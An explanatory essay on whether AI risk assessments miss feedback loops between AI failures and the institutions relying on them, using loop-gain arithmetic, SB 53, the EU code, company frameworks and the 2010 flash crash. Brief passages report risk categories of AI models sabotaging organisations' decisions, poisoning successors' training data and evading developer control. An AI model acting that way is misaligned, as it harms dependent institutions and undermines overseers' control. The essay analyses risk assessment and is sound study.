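# Feedback loops between AI failures and the institutions that depend on AI: do risk assessments miss them?

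## What an amplifying feedback loop is

When an AI system fails, some of the damage comes from the fault itself and some from how the people and organisations that rely on the system respond. For example, a bank may freeze accounts, an agency may send out demands for money, or customers may rush to withdraw their deposits. Anyone assessing the risks of AI in advance needs to estimate how much each contributes, because examining only the fault will give the wrong total whenever the responses add to the damage.

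In an invented example, a bank buys a fraud filter, an AI model that blocks suspicious card payments, from an outside supplier. The supplier ships a faulty update, and the filter starts to block honest customers. When they try again, the filter treats the repeated attempts as a sign of fraud and blocks more payments, which leads to more retries. The faulty update is the *trigger*, the fault or shock that starts an episode. The bank is a *dependent institution*, an organisation whose decisions or services rely on an AI or other automated system it does not fully control. The retries and the blocks form an *amplifying feedback loop*, a circle of causes in which the response to damage produces more damage of the same kind. A *brake* is something that weakens or stops the loop, such as a rule that lets bank staff bypass the filter once complaints pass some level. Reserves and authorities can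 also be brakes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures might grow into catastrophes, points out that an organisation that depends on an AI system may find it hard to switch the system off because it has no workable alternative, even if it still has the legal authority and physical access to do so. A bank with no other way to screen payments is in that position.

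People who assess AI risk describe such episodes beforehand in threat models and risk models. A *threat model* describes how a hazard could lead step by step to harm, and assessors use it to decide what to test and prevent. A *risk model* adds estimates of likelihood and severity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that "risk modeling" has no universally accepted definition and that people often use the two terms interchangeably. Some writers also use "threat" only when there is an adversary. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually assumes an adversary, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company that looks for the capabilities a "threat actor" would need. The broad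 sense is better for accidents, because the narrow one would exclude the fraud filter case, in which nobody intends harm, from the start.

### Common shock, contagion and feedback

A *common shock* is one fault that hits many institutions at once because they share a supplier or a model. For example, a burst water main closes every café in a street on the same morning, though no café's closure causes another's. *Contagion* is damage that passes from one institution to the next. If a builder's client does not pay, the builder cannot pay the timber yard, and the yard then cannot pay its driver. This contagion becomes feedback only if the damage returns to the builder.

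London's Millennium Bridge is a well-known example of feedback. When it opened on 10 June 2000, it began to sway so hard that some walkers clung to the rails, and it then stayed shut for more than 18 months. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) uses the episode to explain financial crises. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step. Once the deck moved, everyone shifted stance to keep their balance, which moved the deck further, and the sway went on after the gust of wind that might have started it had passed. If walkers did not react to the bridge, their pushes should cancel out, since the chance that a thousand people will fall into step by accident is close to zero. Danielsson and Shin argue that the chance was close to one because the walkers were all reacting to the same movement.

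They were probably wrong about the walking in step. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) reviewed observations from about 30 bridges and found little evidence of it. The paper argues that when walkers do fall into step, the sway causes it. Even people who ignore one another add energy to the deck's movement, on average, just by keeping their balance. This makes the example more worrying, because a loop can form without panic or coordination when many people each make a sensible adjustment to the same movement.

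It is useful to distinguish the three mechanisms because they call for different safeguards. *Where the Risks Lie* (Benoît, Colliard and colleagues, 2015), a survey of 220 works on systemic risk in finance, pairs contagion with limits on how much one bank may have at stake with another, and bank runs with deposit insurance. For banks that have all taken the same bet, the matching tool is a capital requirement aimed at that kind of lending. In real episodes, the mechanisms combine. In the survey's example, a bank that suffers a loss of its own sells assets in a hurry. The sale lowers prices for every other holder, and a second bank may take that loss and also lose money it had lent to the first.

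### The amplification factor

The strength of a loop comes down to one number. The *loop gain*, written g, is the further damage that one unit of damage causes in one trip round the loop. Suppose a trigger costs 100 and g is 0.6. The first round of responses adds 60, the second adds 0.6 of that, which is 36, the third 21.6, and so on. Per unit of trigger damage, the total is

S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

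Multiplying every term by g gives

gS = g + g² + g³ + …

which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves S − gS = 1, so

S = 1/(1 − g).

S is the *amplification factor*, the total damage divided by the damage the trigger causes by itself. When g is 0.6, S is 2.5, so the initial loss of 100 grows to a total of 250. When g is 0.8, S is 5 and the total is 500.

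The algebra also answers the opening question, at least for a constant g below 1, because the share of the damage due to responses is g itself. Responses account for 150 of the 250, or 0.6, and for 400 of the 500, or 0.8. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) used this fact to estimate how much of the movement in a market is a reaction to earlier movement. They fitted a model in which each price change can set off others, using trading data from 1998 to 2010 for futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The estimated share due to feedback was about 30% in 1998 and above 70% from 2007. Specialists have since disagreed about how to estimate this share, as the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) records, so the trend is less certain than the logic of the method.

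The same sum can describe contagion, because it adds up rounds of damage regardless of whom they hit. *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011) derives an expression of the 1/(1 − x) form for the spread of bank failures from a small initial shock. In that expression, x measures how susceptible the whole network is, and a separate term measures how well connected the first failed bank was.

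The formula is awkward to use in practice because the total is sensitive to small errors in the estimated gain. This table shows the total damage from a trigger of 100, and how it changes if the true gain is slightly lower or higher than the estimate.

| Loop gain g | Total damage | If g is 0.05 lower | If g is 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 118 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 222 | 286 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 667 |
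| 0.9 | 1,000 | 667 | 2,000 |

An error of 0.05 in the gain hardly matters in a weak loop. When the gain is 0.9, however, estimating it as 0.85 gives a total of 667 and estimating it as 0.95 gives 2,000, while the correct total is 1,000. Climate scientists met this problem early, because warming sets off changes that cause more warming. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, showed that a small error in the gain produces an error in the amplification factor about 1/(1 − g)² times as large. That is 6.25 times at g = 0.6 and 25 times at g = 0.8. They concluded that foreseeable progress in measuring the individual feedbacks would not much narrow the range of possible warming. There is little reason to expect a more precise estimate for a bank and its fraud filter, where nobody has spent decades measuring the gain.

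### When the gain reaches 1

At g = 1, every round does as much damage as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round does more damage than the last. The formula then no longer works (at g = 1.2 it gives an amplification factor of −5), but the damage is still finite at any given moment because each trip round the loop takes time. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) shows that, in chains of events that set off further events, activity levels off when the gain is below 1, grows linearly at exactly 1, and grows exponentially above it. For the same trigger of 100, the total after ten rounds of responses is about 457 with a gain of 0.8, 1,100 with a gain of 1, and about 3,215 with a gain of 1.2.

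Once the gain passes 1, the outcome depends on how long each round lasts and how soon someone intervenes to slow or stop the loop. Rounds can be very short. Filimonov and Sornette counted 194 price changes in one second during the stock market flash crash of May 2010, compared with an average of about 1.5 per second in 2008.

A gain above 1 never lasts, because the loop eventually runs out of things to damage. But an average over a long record can hide the period when the gain was above 1. Sornette simulated systems with a gain of 0.65 that jumped to 1.35 for a while and then fell back. A standard fit, which assumes one constant gain below 1, typically returned 0.96. An analyst would have concluded that the system was always close to 1, when it had been well below 1 most of the time and above it for the rest. He also reconstructed the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South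 Korea, where each case in one group of hospital infections led to almost four more. Transmission had collapsed by 28 May, yet the number of new cases peaked later. Damage can keep rising after the loop has broken, which makes it hard for people in the middle of an episode to know whether their efforts to stop it have worked.

### Tipping points

In many institutions the gain rises with the damage. Reserves, spare staff and spare time absorb small losses. Large losses use these up, and every additional loss then falls on somebody else. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, describes banking networks as "robust-yet-fragile" for this reason. If a shock is smaller than the whole system's spare liquidity, the safest network links every bank to every other, because the links spread the loss, but if large shocks are likely, the safest network has no links.

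A rising gain creates a *tipping point*, a level of damage beyond which the loop sustains itself. Suppose the gain is 0.5 until total damage passes 300, when reserves run out, and 1.2 after that. With a trigger of 140, the total stops at 280. With a trigger of 160, the total reaches 300 after three rounds and 310 after the fourth. The next rounds add 12, 14.4 and 17.3, and they keep growing. The second trigger is only a seventh larger than the first, but someone who had observed only the first would have seen no sign that damage could grow this way.

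The gain can also rise as more participants respond in the same way. Danielsson and Shin report that in tests on the Millennium Bridge, the sway grew only slightly until 156 people were on the deck, then grew sharply with ten more. Belykh and colleagues explain that such thresholds arise because the structure can absorb a certain amount of motion and each walker, on average, reduces that capacity a little. The critical number of walkers is the structure's capacity divided by the average reduction per walker. Similarly, Danielsson and Shin note that a trader who must sell when prices fall does little harm if the trader is small or surrounded by traders with other positions. When a large part of the market follows the same rule, the selling pushes prices down and forces more selling, as it did with British pension funds in September 2022.

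The formula 1/(1 − g) is unreliable when the gain, g, is close to 1. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, replied to Roe and Baker that the formula is a straight-line approximation, good only for small changes, and that the range in which it holds shrinks to nothing as g approaches 1. If the next term of the equation is included, the response at a gain of 1 is finite. Their climate model does produce very large responses to small pushes, but only close to a tipping point. The formula is still a fair estimate when g is well below 1, but close to 1, a more precise value of g is less useful to an assessor than knowing where the reserves run out.

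It also bears on whether the trigger matters. Near a tipping point, the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics is right that the loops matter rather than the triggers, since a trigger can be tiny or even invisible. Far below a tipping point, total damage is the size of the trigger multiplied by a fixed factor, so halving the trigger halves the damage.

### Damping feedback

Many responses reduce damage. Engineers and climate scientists call these *negative* feedbacks and the amplifying ones *positive*, though "positive" doesn't mean good. In the formula, a damping response has a g below zero. If each unit of damage leads to a response that removes half a unit, g is −0.5, the amplification factor is 1/1.5, and a trigger of 100 ends at about 67. Damping fails when g is below −1, because each correction then overshoots by more than the last, as when someone keeps overcorrecting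 a slow shower tap and the water alternates between scalding and freezing.

A brake can help even if the gain stays positive. In the loop with a gain of 0.8, an initial 100 grows to 500. A brake that cuts the gain to 0.5 reduces that total to 200 if it works from the start, or to 308 if it takes hold only after two rounds of responses. Regulators sometimes act as a brake by suspending their own rules. Danielsson and Shin recount that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British authorities suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. The test was meant to keep each insurer safe, but enforcing it on all of them at once in a falling market would have pushed them to sell shares together.

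Whether a given loop amplifies or damps therefore has to be measured, because intuition is a poor guide. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026), a study of 2,787 electricity contracts, found that about 95% of orders were reactions to earlier orders. This gain was almost the same in stressed and normal periods (0.956 and 0.952), although one would expect it to rise under stress. Stress did change where the orders went, with more of them spilling over from hourly contracts into quarter-hourly ones. Orders are not losses, so this does not refute the argument about reserves, but it does show that the gain does not always rise under stress. Few such measurements exist for AI. *SoK* (2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, lists as an open research question the conditions under which AI systems amplify or dampen the spread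 of failures.

Even switching off the faulty fraud filter, the most obvious response, could either reduce the problem or amplify it. The false blocks would end, but if the bank's staff then have to check payments by hand and there are too few of them, the queue delays honest payments just as the filter did, customers resubmit them, and the queue gets longer.

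## What AI risk assessments count and what they leave out

The harms a risk assessment is designed to count determine whether it would allow for the queue at the bank. Critics say that AI risk assessments treat each failure as an isolated event and that they leave out how banks, agencies and customers respond. These are separate faults, and the laws, company policies and risk models now in use differ on both.

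### California's "single incident"

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), its law on the most advanced AI models, on 29 September 2025. It covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and it puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the act in the AGORA database of AI laws, contains the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, "arising from a single incident". During the incident, the model must also be doing one of the following:

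- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude some large harms. If errors by one model cost 1,000 firms $5 million each in separate incidents over a year, the total is $5 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold.

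They may exclude less than they seem to, because the act does not define "incident" and the model only has to contribute materially to the harm. Suppose a model attacks a payment network without human oversight, and frightened customers then withdraw their deposits until a bank fails. A court could plausibly treat the attack and the run as one incident and count the whole loss, including what the withdrawals added. On that reading, the act counts harm from a feedback loop if the loop starts with the kind of event the act covers.

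SB 53 misses these feedback loops mostly because its definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain kinds of model behavior. A fraud filter that blocks honest customers is not attacking anyone or escaping anyone's control, so it falls outside the definition even if it runs on a frontier model and the retries and blocks bring the bank down. The act also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover a federal agency that trusted a faulty model and lawfully demanded money from thousands of people.

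Routine review is unlikely to change this. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

The act also will not produce much evidence about how organisations respond to incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Nobody has to record what the affected organisations did next, although an analyst would need that information to estimate a loop gain.

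### Cascades in the European code

The European Union's AI Act calls a risk from a general-purpose model *systemic* if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the developer, through the firms that build on the model, to their customers. The definition is not limited to single incidents, so the 1,000 separate mishaps could count. But a risk can propagate without any feedback. A fault that reaches 1,000 firms through one supplier is a common shock, and it becomes contagion if those firms then harm their customers, but the damage does not have to return to its source in either case.

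The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the detailed duties. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign as a way of complying with the Act. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Measure 2.1 requires a company to identify the systemic risks that its model poses, and Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for each risk, in "appropriate" number and detail. Measure 3.3 requires the company to model each risk with methods that are at least state of the art, and Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or just a word such as "moderate".

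None of these measures mentions feedback. Appendix 1 comes closest, with a list of six characteristics that can help make a risk systemic. One is "compounding or cascading", meaning that the risk can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions. Another is "asymmetric impact", where a few actors or events have a disproportionate effect. A high amplification factor would produce this pattern, but so would a powerful weapon.

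The appendix does have some indirect force. When a company lists possible risks under Measure 2.1, it must use Appendix 1 to help analyse the nature of each one. Measure 3.3 then requires the modelling to take account of that analysis, so a company that had noted a possible chain reaction could not properly ignore it in its model.

However, the code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. These enter the assessment automatically, and Measure 2.1 does not require the same analysis of their characteristics. As a result, nothing prompts companies to look for cascades in the risks they are certain to model.

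An accident at a bank would have to qualify by the longer route. It might, since the code's examples include major accidents and risks to critical sectors and to economic security, and its list of risk sources includes unreliable performance and the number of business users. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. That would be hard to show for a filter that mistakes retries for fraud, because a much simpler filter could make the same mistake.

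The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods could eventually matter more than the appendix. The European Commission's text defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. There is no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. If researchers developed good methods for modelling feedback loops, signatories would arguably have to adopt them even if the code did not change.

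The criticism that risk assessments miss feedback loops therefore applies only partly to the European code. The code refers to cascades, but a company could follow it without modelling any feedback loops. Outsiders also cannot easily find out what companies have done. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, including their assumptions about how customers will use the model, but they publish only summaries, and only "as necessary". The code requires better incident records than California does. Companies must report the chain of events that led to a serious incident and investigate its effects as well as its causes. A bank's response to the fault would appear in these records if the company counted it as one of the effects.

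### Where company frameworks stop

AI companies publish *safety frameworks*, policies that specify which model capabilities require stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds for cyberattacks in the frameworks that companies had published by January 2026. The table shows the chain of causes in several of these thresholds, through to its last step.

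| Company | What crosses the threshold | Last step in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High" level) | The model automates whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | What the model can do |
| Magic | Attacks become ten times cheaper | The attacker's costs |
| Google | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Expected harm, with no account of how it builds up |
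| Meta | An outcome such as an automated attack on a well-defended network, or large-scale fraud | The attack or fraud |

None of the entries in the last column includes a response by a victim. OpenAI's threshold leaves out even the first round of damage, so it would be odd to fault it for leaving out feedback. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability is a source of risk, and that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its result. In their survey, they found that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at capabilities, and that published scenarios rarely cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. A threshold can still be useful as an alarm, which only has to go off early enough, but people go wrong when they read it as a measure of how much harm to expect.

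Anthropic's earlier framework also relied on capability thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic rewrote in February, goes further and provides for regular risk reports on the company's activities as a whole, covering its safeguards as well as its models.

The first of them, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out the same month and covered four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. It defines "catastrophic risk" more broadly than SB 53 does, as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. For each threat, Anthropic also looks beyond its own failures and estimates the risk if every AI developer had similar models and practices.

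The sabotage threat comes closest to addressing institutions that depend on AI. It concerns AI models that powerful organisations use heavily, for example to write large amounts of critical code, and that might tamper with those organisations' systems or decisions. Anthropic includes "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, so the threat doesn't require a hostile model. Anthropic examines eight pathways, one of which is the sabotage of decisions within major governments.

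However, the chain ends with a higher probability of some later catastrophe, and Anthropic prioritizes cases that would raise that probability by half or more. The definition of the threat does not cover what happens when a government finds the tampering and must decide whether to switch the model off, with or without a replacement.

Anthropic considers feedback loops within AI development. In one pathway, a model poisons the training data of future models, which could then do the same to their successors. When assessing the threat from automated research, the company gives special attention to AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could bring many further risks. Its analysts apply this reasoning to AI developers, whose work they can observe, and say they know less about how others use the models.

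The next report, in August 2026, kept much the same scope. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the 186-page document, lists the report's threats as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The list omits ordinary misleading output, although a wrong answer that many institutions act on is an obvious way for a feedback loop to start.

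Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also became less confident in its low rating for automated research, partly because its models had become too capable for the best tests to measure. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against weapons misuse. Those reasons concern the company's own tests and safeguards, and a bank's growing dependence on the models over the same six months would not have given Anthropic a comparable reason to revise a rating.

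The charge of treating failures as isolated events does not fit these reports. They do stop before institutions respond.

### How scenario-based models estimate harm

Some researchers want to replace capability thresholds with estimates of the harm itself. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as the product of three terms:

risk = frequency of triggering events × probability that the whole chain of events follows × harm if it does.

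To quantify AI risk, assessors divide a field such as cybercrime into scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. They break each scenario into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose evidence about AI, such as test scores, and ask experts how much a model with a given score would change each number in that estimate. The experts give ranges, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges to produce a spread of possible losses. The result can support a claim such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year". Regulators can compare such a claim with a limit, as they do in aviation, where American rules require that failures that would bring down an aircraft happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

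The fraud filter shows how this method handles a feedback loop. Suppose the supplier ships 12 updates a year. Each update has a 0.05 chance of being faulty, the bank's tests have a 0.5 chance of missing the fault, and the faulty filter then has a 0.4 chance of running long enough to block many customers. Multiplying these gives 0.01 such episodes per update, or 0.12 a year. If the wrongly blocked payments in each episode cost $10 million, the expected loss is $1.2 million a year.

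However, if the retries create a loop with a gain of 0.8, the damage per episode is $50 million and the expected loss is $6 million a year. The earlier estimate is too low because its harm figure covered only the first round. An analyst who based that figure on the full cost of past episodes would have included the loop's effect without knowing that the loop existed.

Past totals are therefore a partial remedy, with the serious drawback that a single figure for harm cannot show the benefit of weakening the feedback loop. If the bank lets staff bypass the filter once complaints pass some level, and this cuts the gain from 0.8 to 0.5, the damage per episode falls from $50 million to $20 million and the expected annual loss from $6 million to $2.4 million. The formula has terms for how often updates go wrong and how well the bank tests them, so it can show the benefit of improving either. It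 has no term for responses, so it would not reflect the benefit of the bypass unless someone revised the harm figure by hand.

Adding up separate scenarios also misses the extra damage when triggers coincide. In the earlier tipping point example, the gain jumps from 0.5 to 1.2 once damage passes 300. Two triggers of 80 that strike in different years each end at 160, for a total of 320. If they strike together, they act as one trigger of 160, and the damage passes 300 and keeps growing. Modeling each scenario separately would give 320 in both cases.

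A related shortcut is to assume that the parameters within a scenario are independent of one another. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, most current models rely on this assumption, which is rarely justified. The shortcut is tempting because the number of pairs to check grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

The criticism that risk assessments miss feedback loops applies to the method of Murray and colleagues, but they had already stated most of it themselves. They designed the method for the four risks that the European code names, tested it mainly on cyberattacks, and do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that rely on "cascading effects over time", such as disruption of the labour market.

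### Why trees and networks cannot hold a loop

The diagrams that analysts use to lay out these chains don't show feedback loops, because their branches never lead back to the starting point. A *fault tree* starts from a disaster, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from a first failure and branches forwards according to whether each safeguard works. In 1975, American nuclear regulators published the first large study to use both.

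An event tree can still include responses, because operators' actions are among the steps that may succeed or fail. If an operator fails to close a valve, for example, the accident continues. But the tree only allows for a response that limits the accident or fails to. In the bank's case, the filter works as its designers intended, and by blocking the retries it adds to the damage.

A *Bayesian network* is more flexible. It consists of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. The analyst multiplies the relevant entries to find the probability of any situation that specifies a state for every variable. This works only if no path of arrows leads back to its start.

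A small example shows why. Let blocks and retries each be either high or normal. Suppose that when blocks are high, retries are high with probability 0.9, and when blocks are normal, retries are high with probability 0.1. Suppose that blocks depend on retries in the same way. With arrows in both directions, the four possible situations get these values:

- both high: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- blocks high, retries normal: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
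- blocks normal, retries high: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- both normal: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

They add up to 1.64. Since the probabilities of all possible situations must add up to 1, these values are not probabilities at all.

A standard Bayesian network can model contagion but not feedback, because its arrows cannot form a loop. In their January paper, Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for AI risk and cite a study that used one to model domino effects in industrial plants, where a small failure in one unit can spread into a major disaster. If each unit fails only once, the arrows can follow the damage from unit to unit without returning to an earlier one.

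A standard network cannot represent a loop "directly", but modellers usually get round this by giving each variable a separate copy for each moment. Blocks at nine o'clock affect retries at five past, which affect blocks at ten past, so no arrow points back in time. The modeller then has more numbers to estimate and must decide how many rounds to include. For a trigger of 100 and a gain of 0.6, three rounds of responses bring the total to about 218 out of an eventual 250. With a gain of 0.8, they bring it to only about 295 out of 500. A model that stops after three rounds therefore misses more of the total when the loop is stronger.

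In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues write that traditional approaches "struggle to account for dynamic feedback loops and interacting effects", and that most current risk models are snapshots of one likely attack on a defender who does not adapt. This gives some support to the charge that risk assessments miss feedback loops, but the remark about feedback comes from their own review of existing methods, not from a finding that all 22 experts endorsed. They are also mostly describing feedback between defenders who adapt and attackers who change tactics. The paper covers misuse and some kinds of loss of control, so it largely leaves out feedback that involves no adversary, such as a bank's customers retrying their payments.

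### The dispute over scope

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from Complexity Theory for AI Governance* that AI systems and their surroundings have many properties of complex systems such as climates and epidemics, including feedback and cascading effects that can lead to extreme outcomes. If so, an assessor cannot find the risk of the whole system by examining each part and adding up the results.

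*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a very capable AI, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until an event it could once have absorbed leads to collapse. The same event may be harmless this year and disastrous in five years, when the society's reserves are smaller. Defining a catastrophe as a single incident would direct attention to the last event and away from the years of erosion that made it dangerous.

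Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and participation. In their account, as AI replaces both, people lose influence over each of these systems, and a loss in one makes it harder to resist losses in the others. For example, companies that need few workers could use their wealth to shape the laws that might otherwise have protected workers. An assessor who began by listing possible failures would miss this process, because every AI system involved may be working as its owner intended.

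These arguments make a strong case against definitions that count only sudden events, but they are weaker evidence about feedback loops in particular institutions. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues measured how strongly a feedback loop amplifies failures, and the processes they describe could take many years, during which people may respond and reduce the damage. It would be much easier to check the more modest claim that a faulty filter can clog a bank's operations in a morning.

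There is also a good case for a narrow scope, mainly because narrow risks are easier to test. A developer can check in a laboratory whether a model writes working attack code, but not how 400 banks and their customers would react to a bad update. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that the available data justified more complex models, and the paper warns that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. The arithmetic of feedback loops supports these concerns. When a loop's gain is close to 1, small errors change the total so much that a precise-looking figure could be worse than no figure.

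A narrow scope can also direct attention to harm that nobody can undo. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists five tests for the risks it tracks most closely, and the last is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". A pandemic passes that test, but a morning of blocked payments does not, because the bank can apologise and put the payments through. However, whether a harm can be undone depends partly on how people respond to it. If all the bank's customers leave because of the blocked payments, the bank may fail, and that is not easy to reverse. An assessor who excludes a risk because its initial damage is reversible has assumed that the later damage will be reversible too.

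Assessors can estimate the full harm from an AI failure without deciding who should pay for it. If the bank kept too few staff to check payments by hand, much of the damage follows from its own decision, and it seems unfair to charge the whole sum to the developer. The estimate can still include that damage, just as fire investigators can report that a blocked exit made a fire deadlier without blaming the maker of the faulty heater for the blocked exit.

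Finally, developers cannot see inside their customers' operations. Anthropic says in its February report that it knows less about how others use its models than about its own use, although it expects major governments and technology companies to rely on them substantially. Many firms also sell products built on a model, so the model's developer may not know that a bank is using it. This argument is persuasive about how customers would respond, but less so about how many there are, because a developer can often count its business customers by industry. The European Commission's text already treats the number of business users as a source of risk.

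These points justify a developer in not quantifying feedback loops inside other institutions, but they do not justify presenting first-round damage as the total. A developer can state where its estimate stops in one sentence, as Murray and colleagues do in their paper. The estimate is a lower bound only if the institutions' responses add to the damage, because if they reduce it, the estimate is too high. Until someone knows which effect the responses have, the developer cannot call the estimate a lower or an upper bound.

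The institutions and their supervisors are more likely than AI developers to provide that knowledge. A bank can measure the wait in its own queue. Central banks can compare how different banks respond, and some already warn about AI models that many lenders share.

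## The stock market flash crash of May 2010

Regulators have an unusually full record of how an entire market responded to one large sale on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Within about half an hour, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered, in what is now called the *flash crash*. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index of large companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. Most trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, so few people would call them AI, but investors and brokers depended on them much as the bank depends on its fraud filter.

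The official account is a joint report by staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every trade in the market where the fall began, across more than 15,000 accounts. The regulators used its early results.

### The afternoon of 6 May

The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in prices. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with prices already volatile because of fears about European debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

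At first there were enough buyers. Some were investors who wanted the contracts. Others were *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little for long. A third group, *arbitrageurs*, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap E-minis and sold shares or funds that track the same index. This spread the selling pressure to the share markets.

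The high-frequency traders soon held as much as they were willing to and began to sell. With few other buyers left, they sold largely to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. By then, the mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

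At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, called Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop Logic halts trading when a chain of *stop orders* (standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level) would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopens with an auction, as it does every morning. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

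Many individual shares had yet to reach their lowest prices, because the fall had set off small investors' stop orders and there was almost nobody to buy from them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% higher or lower than at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level, and most shares had recovered too.

### How the volume rule amplified the selling

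The 9% rule created a feedback loop because the program's own sales added to the volume that determined its next sales. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post dated one day after the joint report, describes the crash this way.

The numbers that follow are an illustration, since nobody knows how much trading each sale caused. Let m be the market volume, in contracts, that results from each contract the program sells, including the sale itself. If the buyer keeps the contract, m is 1. If the buyer resells it to someone who also resells it, m is 3. In the next minute the program sells 9% of that volume, so the loop gain is

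g = 0.09m.

The gain passes 1 once m exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11. The table shows what happens when the program sells 1,000 contracts more than it otherwise would have.

| Volume per contract sold (m) | Loop gain g | Further sales in the next three minutes | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 90, 8, 1 | 1,099 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 450, 203, 91 | 1,818 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 900, 810, 729 | 10,000 |
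| 15 | 1.35 | 1,350, 1,823, 2,460 | Grows until the order runs out |

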